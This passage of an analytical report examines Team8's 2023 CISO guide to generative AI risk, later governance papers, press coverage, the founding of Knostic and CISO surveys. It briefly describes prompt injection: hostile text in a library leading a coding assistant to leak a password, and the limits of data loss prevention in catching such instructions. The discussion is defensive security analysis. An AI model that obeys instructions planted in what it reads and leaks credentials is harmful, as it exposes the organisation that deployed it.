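Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, recruiting them by email and through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The survey probably took place in early 2024, since ChatGPT's enterprise plan was five months old at the time. Of these people, 103 (46 percent) said their organization had a policy on generative AI. The others said that it had none or that they did not know of one.

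Each participant answered eleven true-or-false questions about how ChatGPT handles data, and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. Participants whose organizations had policies did better, but still averaged less than 40 percent correct, compared with 36 percent for the whole sample. The correlation between having a policy and scoring well was 0.15, equivalent to a gap of about five percentage points, or a little over half a question. Ninety percent of participants wrongly believed that OpenAI would anonymize their personal information. This supports Evron's view that policies should not assume technical knowledge.

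The survey cannot show that policies caused the better scores, because the researchers questioned people only once and the policies were not randomly assigned. The researchers concede that organizations more alert to privacy may have both policies and better-informed staff. Employees interested in privacy are also more likely to have noticed that a policy exists.

The results provide little evidence about training or bans. Only 12 participants said their organization required training or similar preparation before they could use the tools, while 47 reported a rule about removing identifying details from prompts. Because so few had to take training, the low scores are weak evidence against it. The survey also did not count leaks, and it left out employees who had obeyed a ban, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT.

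Survey participants whose organizations had a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Clear rules may make people more confident, or organizations may write rules once they already use the tool widely. Nothing in the survey suggests that a policy discourages use.

### What the CISO Village changed in 2025

In the Village's May 2025 paper, Young and colleagues turned the guide's working groups into a more formal steering committee. They say a company can use a suitable existing data, risk or ethics committee. The committee informs business units that use AI but gives them no vote, and engineering leaders vote only if the company's products contain AI. Read literally, this could leave the invented firm's head of engineering without a vote on the coding assistant, which helps to write the product but is not part of it, so the firm should give her one.

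The paper also divides responsibilities between the AI provider and its customer. The provider is responsible for the base model, its infrastructure and API security. The customer is responsible for prompts, access, connections to other systems and checking the output. They share responsibility for matters such as privacy and incident response. This is a useful correction for companies that think an enterprise contract has taken care of security, but the division doesn't settle every case. If hostile text in a library makes the coding assistant leak a password, the provider's model followed the instruction, but the customer gave the assistant access to the password. Young and colleagues rightly want contracts to define each side's duties.

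Their timetable has four phases:

- **Weeks 1 to 4:** List every AI system in use, including shadow AI, draft policies, set up the committee and start awareness training.
- **Months 2 and 3:** Extend existing security controls to AI and monitor how staff use it.
- **Months 4 to 6:** Build AI checks into purchasing and software development, and strengthen controls such as role-based access, which limits what each person or system can reach according to its job.
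- **Ongoing:** Track new threats, audit AI decisions and talk to regulators.

Starting with an inventory makes sense, because a policy can't cover tools the company doesn't know about. But the access controls come in the fourth month, which is too late for the invented firm. It should limit what the coding assistant can reach before the first developer turns it on.

Young and colleagues are also hopeful about adapting older tools. For example, they want companies to extend data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the company, to detect prompt injection. The software can recognize card numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format, but an attacker can phrase a hostile instruction in endless ways. The software will therefore probably be better at stopping stolen data from leaving than at detecting the instruction that caused the theft.

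The 2025 paper adds a timetable and a clearer division of labor, but drops the guide's risk ratings, threat modeling and policy template. It also has no advice on opting out of training or on how long suppliers keep data. A CISO would benefit from using both, the guide for its risk analysis and the later paper for how to organize the work. Neither paper reports a test of its controls, so a company should count its own incidents before and after adopting them.

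## How the press reported the guide and how security teams used it

### One story, many headlines

Many people who heard about the guide in April 2023 probably did so through a single Bloomberg story. Bloomberg had a copy before the release, and other outlets then ran its story, some with light edits. They included the trade site ITPro Today, Taipei Times (2023), Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2023). Most of the seemingly wide coverage therefore reflects Bloomberg's reading of the guide.

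ITPro Today's headline was "ChatGPT Poised to Expose Corporate Secrets". The guide did rate the exposure of confidential data as a high risk, but "poised" suggests that a leak is imminent, and the guide concluded that companies could manage the risk. Bloomberg's story included that conclusion only in its fourth paragraph, and only in its fifth that the guide rejected the fear that one user's prompt could appear in another's answer.

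Two Asian reprints, The Star's *ChatGPT poised to expose corporate secrets, cyber firm warns* (2023) and the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT usage could open companies to leaks of corporate secrets and lawsuits*, attributed the warning to a "cyber firm" in their headlines. Bloomberg correctly called Team8 a venture firm in its first sentence. People who read only the headlines would not have known that the warning came from an investor in security companies.

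Bloomberg's story contains a mistake that makes ChatGPT sound safer than it was. It says the guide stressed that chatbot queries are not used to train LLMs, but the passage it quotes as support rules out only real-time updating, not later training on stored prompts. This claim, in the fifth paragraph, could have falsely reassured hurried readers, while the headline could have alarmed them more than was warranted.

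Shorter versions dropped some of the qualifications. Bloomberg wrote that companies "could be putting" confidential information at risk and that erasing it would be very difficult. Recognize wrote in its summary that generative AI "is putting" corporate secrets at risk and that deletion may be impossible, but kept the guide's caveat about future models. Zhang (2023), in *ChatGPT May Leak Trade Secrets*, wrote that companies may be "compromising" customer information, which is a stronger claim than putting it at risk.

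The summary at the top of the South China Morning Post version changed the substance of the guide's warning. It said hackers could exploit sensitive data that companies could not easily erase from chatbots, while the guide's own example was an attack through a connected application. A security chief who relied on the summary might monitor what employees type but never check what their applications can access.

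### Dark Reading's calmer account

Lawton's article for Dark Reading quoted the same passage on real-time updating, but put it before the list of high risks, under a headline saying that the sky isn't falling. He opened with a complaint about hyperbole and praised the guide for addressing "realistic" risks. His article is closer to the guide's conclusion than Bloomberg's headline was, but it is a little too reassuring because it doesn't mention the ChatGPT fault of March 2023.

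Lawton also interviewed four people from outside Team8. In the article, they give their views on the subject but don't comment on the guide itself.

Richard Bird, chief security officer at the security company Traceable AI, argued that "AI isn't the key threat here, human behavior is." He thought most companies were struggling to protect their data even before generative AI, and that employees were now using it without restraint or awareness of the consequences. He also said most companies were in a much worse position than six months earlier, but gave no figures.

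Bird's view fits the Samsung engineers who pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, but not EchoLeak, a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no employee mistake. Companies that took Bird's view literally would spend their money on training and too little on limiting what an assistant can access.

Andrew Obadiaru, the CISO of Cobalt Labs, worried that anybody could use the technology on a personal device without a security review. That is also the main weakness of a ban. He suggested that iPhone users would adapt faster because they are used to Siri, and might be more likely to enter data that should stay inside the company. The article includes no evidence for this guess.

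Chris Hetner, a cybersecurity advisor at Nasdaq, would start by asking who has access to the platform and what data and code they will put into it, which is close to the guide's first question. Sagar Samtani of Indiana University pointed out that companies also download open-source models, many of which have vulnerabilities, and need to know which ones they are running. He thought LLMs could help security teams draw up such inventories and incident response plans.

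### Who passed the guide on

Press coverage shows that people could have heard of the guide, but not that anyone used it. Istari's summary and Talon's download page are some evidence that the guide was distributed.

Both companies had business ties to Team8. Talon Cyber Security (2021) named Team8 among the investors in its $26 million seed round, two years before the guide came out. Istari, which the Singaporean investment company Temasek founded, lists Team8 as one of the venture firms it works with to track new security technology. These two cases therefore can't show that the guide spread on its merits among companies with no connection to Team8.

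Cross and Evron's talk at the SANS summit is also slight evidence that the guide was used in teaching. An online video index listed the recording with 418 views, on a channel with 64,200 subscribers. The count is undated and leaves out everyone who attended the summit. Both speakers had worked on the guide, so the talk isn't evidence that other people taught from it.

There is even less evidence that companies adopted the guide. These accounts include no example of a company that wrote its policy from the guide's template or introduced a control because of it. Some may have done so without reporting it, since companies seldom publish their internal security policies and a CISO has no reason to announce that they borrowed from a free PDF. The dozens of security chiefs who contributed are the most likely users because they had already spent time on the text. Showing that the guide shaped corporate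 policy would require evidence such as a published policy that credits it or a CISO's account of applying it.

### Evron and Yu start a company

Evron and Sounil Yu, one of the guide's listed contributors, founded the AI security company Knostic in late 2023, within about eight months of the guide's publication. The company announced itself publicly on April 11, 2024, with $3.3 million in funding (Knostic, 2024). Its named investors did not include Team8. A later round brought the total to $14 million, according to CTech's *AI security startup Knostic raises $11M to stop corporate leaks*.

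Knostic sells software that limits what a company's internal chatbot tells each employee. In Kovacs's *Knostic Emerges From Stealth With Enterprise Gen-AI Access Controls*, Evron gives the example of an intern who asks about expected layoffs and gets the same answer as the chief executive. That can do harm even if no data leaves the company. Press accounts of the guide mostly covered secrets reaching a supplier or an attacker, so Evron and Yu built their business on a part of the problem that had received less attention.

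Evron's emphasis had also changed. In 2023 he wrote that existing policies should cover many of the risks. A year later, Knostic was telling customers that older methods such as permission-based access control "fall short" and that they needed new ones. The two statements are compatible, since a sound policy can still lack a tool to enforce it. But Knostic sold such a tool, so it had a commercial interest in making the second claim. Michael Rogers, the retired admiral who had endorsed the guide, also provided a quotation praising Knostic.

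In CTech's *Knostic raises $3.3 million for enterprise GenAI access control*, Knostic was asked what its founders brought to the business. It cited the CISO community Evron had built at Team8, which it said had more than 500 members, and spoke of "unprecedented access to the market". This is unusually direct confirmation that the community behind the guide had commercial value. It doesn't show that Evron was planning a company when he wrote the guide. He may equally have worked on the problem for a year and then decided it was serious enough to commit his career to.

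### What the Village's members said in 2025

Team8 surveys security chiefs every year. Team8 (2024) drew on more than 80, and *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025) drew on more than 110 from what Team8 calls some of the world's most influential enterprises. AI risk was their top security priority in 2025, ahead of third-party risk and fixing known software flaws. Their most urgent concerns were securing AI agents (37 percent) and securing employees' use of AI tools (36 percent).

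FIR Risk Advisory's *110 CISOs Told Us What Keeps Them Up at Night* gives 39 percent for agents, rather than the 37 percent in Team8's own summary, which is the better source. Claims Journal (2025) reports "nearly 40%", which could fit either figure. The difference is about two people in a group of 110. Only about one person separates agents from employee use, so the order of the two isn't meaningful.

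One in four respondents reported an AI-generated attack in the past year. Team8 suggests the real number may be higher, because most such attacks are hard to distinguish from human work. The reported number could also be too high, because a CISO usually can't tell whether a model or a competent criminal wrote a fluent phishing email, and in 2025 many would have guessed a model.

Nearly 70 percent of the companies already had AI agents in production, but almost half still restricted employees' AI tools or allowed only those on an approved list. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Team8 thinks such lists could cause friction with executives who want to expand the use of AI, and that companies urgently need controls that would let them permit tools by default. Friction is a real drawback, but a careful firm with sensitive data might still choose an approved list, as the invented payroll company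 did.

Team8 concluded in its 2023 guide that companies could manage the risks of generative AI. Two years later, in a passage about employee use quoted by Claims Journal, it said that very few organizations were "getting it right". Both can be true, but the later remark suggests that managing the risks was harder in practice than the guide had implied.

The survey doesn't show how common any of this is among companies in general, because Team8 surveyed its own network, which consists largely of security chiefs at big companies who have chosen to spend time with a venture firm. They probably have bigger budgets than most and more interest in new products. Even a random sample of 110 respondents would give the 37 percent figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Some of the results also suit Team8's business, such as the 60 percent who preferred the best specialist product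 for each job to one large supplier's platform, but others don't, such as the drop in the share reporting a budget increase, from 70 percent the year before to 52 percent.

The survey also can't show whether the guide changed anything. That would require comparing companies that used the guide with similar companies that didn't, preferably with figures from before April 2023. Team8 doesn't say in its summary whether respondents had read the guide.

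### Did CISOs become responsible for AI?

Evron told Lawton that some interpretations of upcoming European Union regulation might make CISOs responsible for AI, turning them into "Ambassadors of Trust". He said this would be good for the role.

Splunk, a security software company owned by Cisco, paid for a much larger survey than Team8's. Oxford Economics questioned 650 CISOs in nine countries in July and August 2025. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 96 percent of them were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk sells to CISOs and has reason to flatter them, but Evron would be right about the trend even if the true figure were much lower.

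He was probably less right about the cause. Only two of the nine countries, France and Germany, belong to the EU. European law can reach foreign companies that do business in the EU, but it is unlikely to explain a near-unanimous answer from a group that included CISOs in India, Japan and the United States. Splunk attributes the new duty to changing leadership priorities and says boards are mandating the use of AI.

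"Responsible" is also ambiguous. A CISO who decides which models the company may use would presumably answer yes, but so might one who only sits on a committee. Splunk calls CISOs the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organizations but also describes them vetting AI proposals on committees with other departments. Hollis advises CISOs to influence AI governance but resist sole responsibility for it, which suggests that companies are not yet dividing the work sensibly.

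In Splunk's survey, 79 percent of CISOs said their role had become significantly more complex. The share worried about their own liability for security incidents rose from 56 percent to 78 percent in a year. Splunk doesn't say how much of that increase was due to AI, but 78 percent also ranked data leaks as their top concern about AI, a risk the guide had rated high in 2023.
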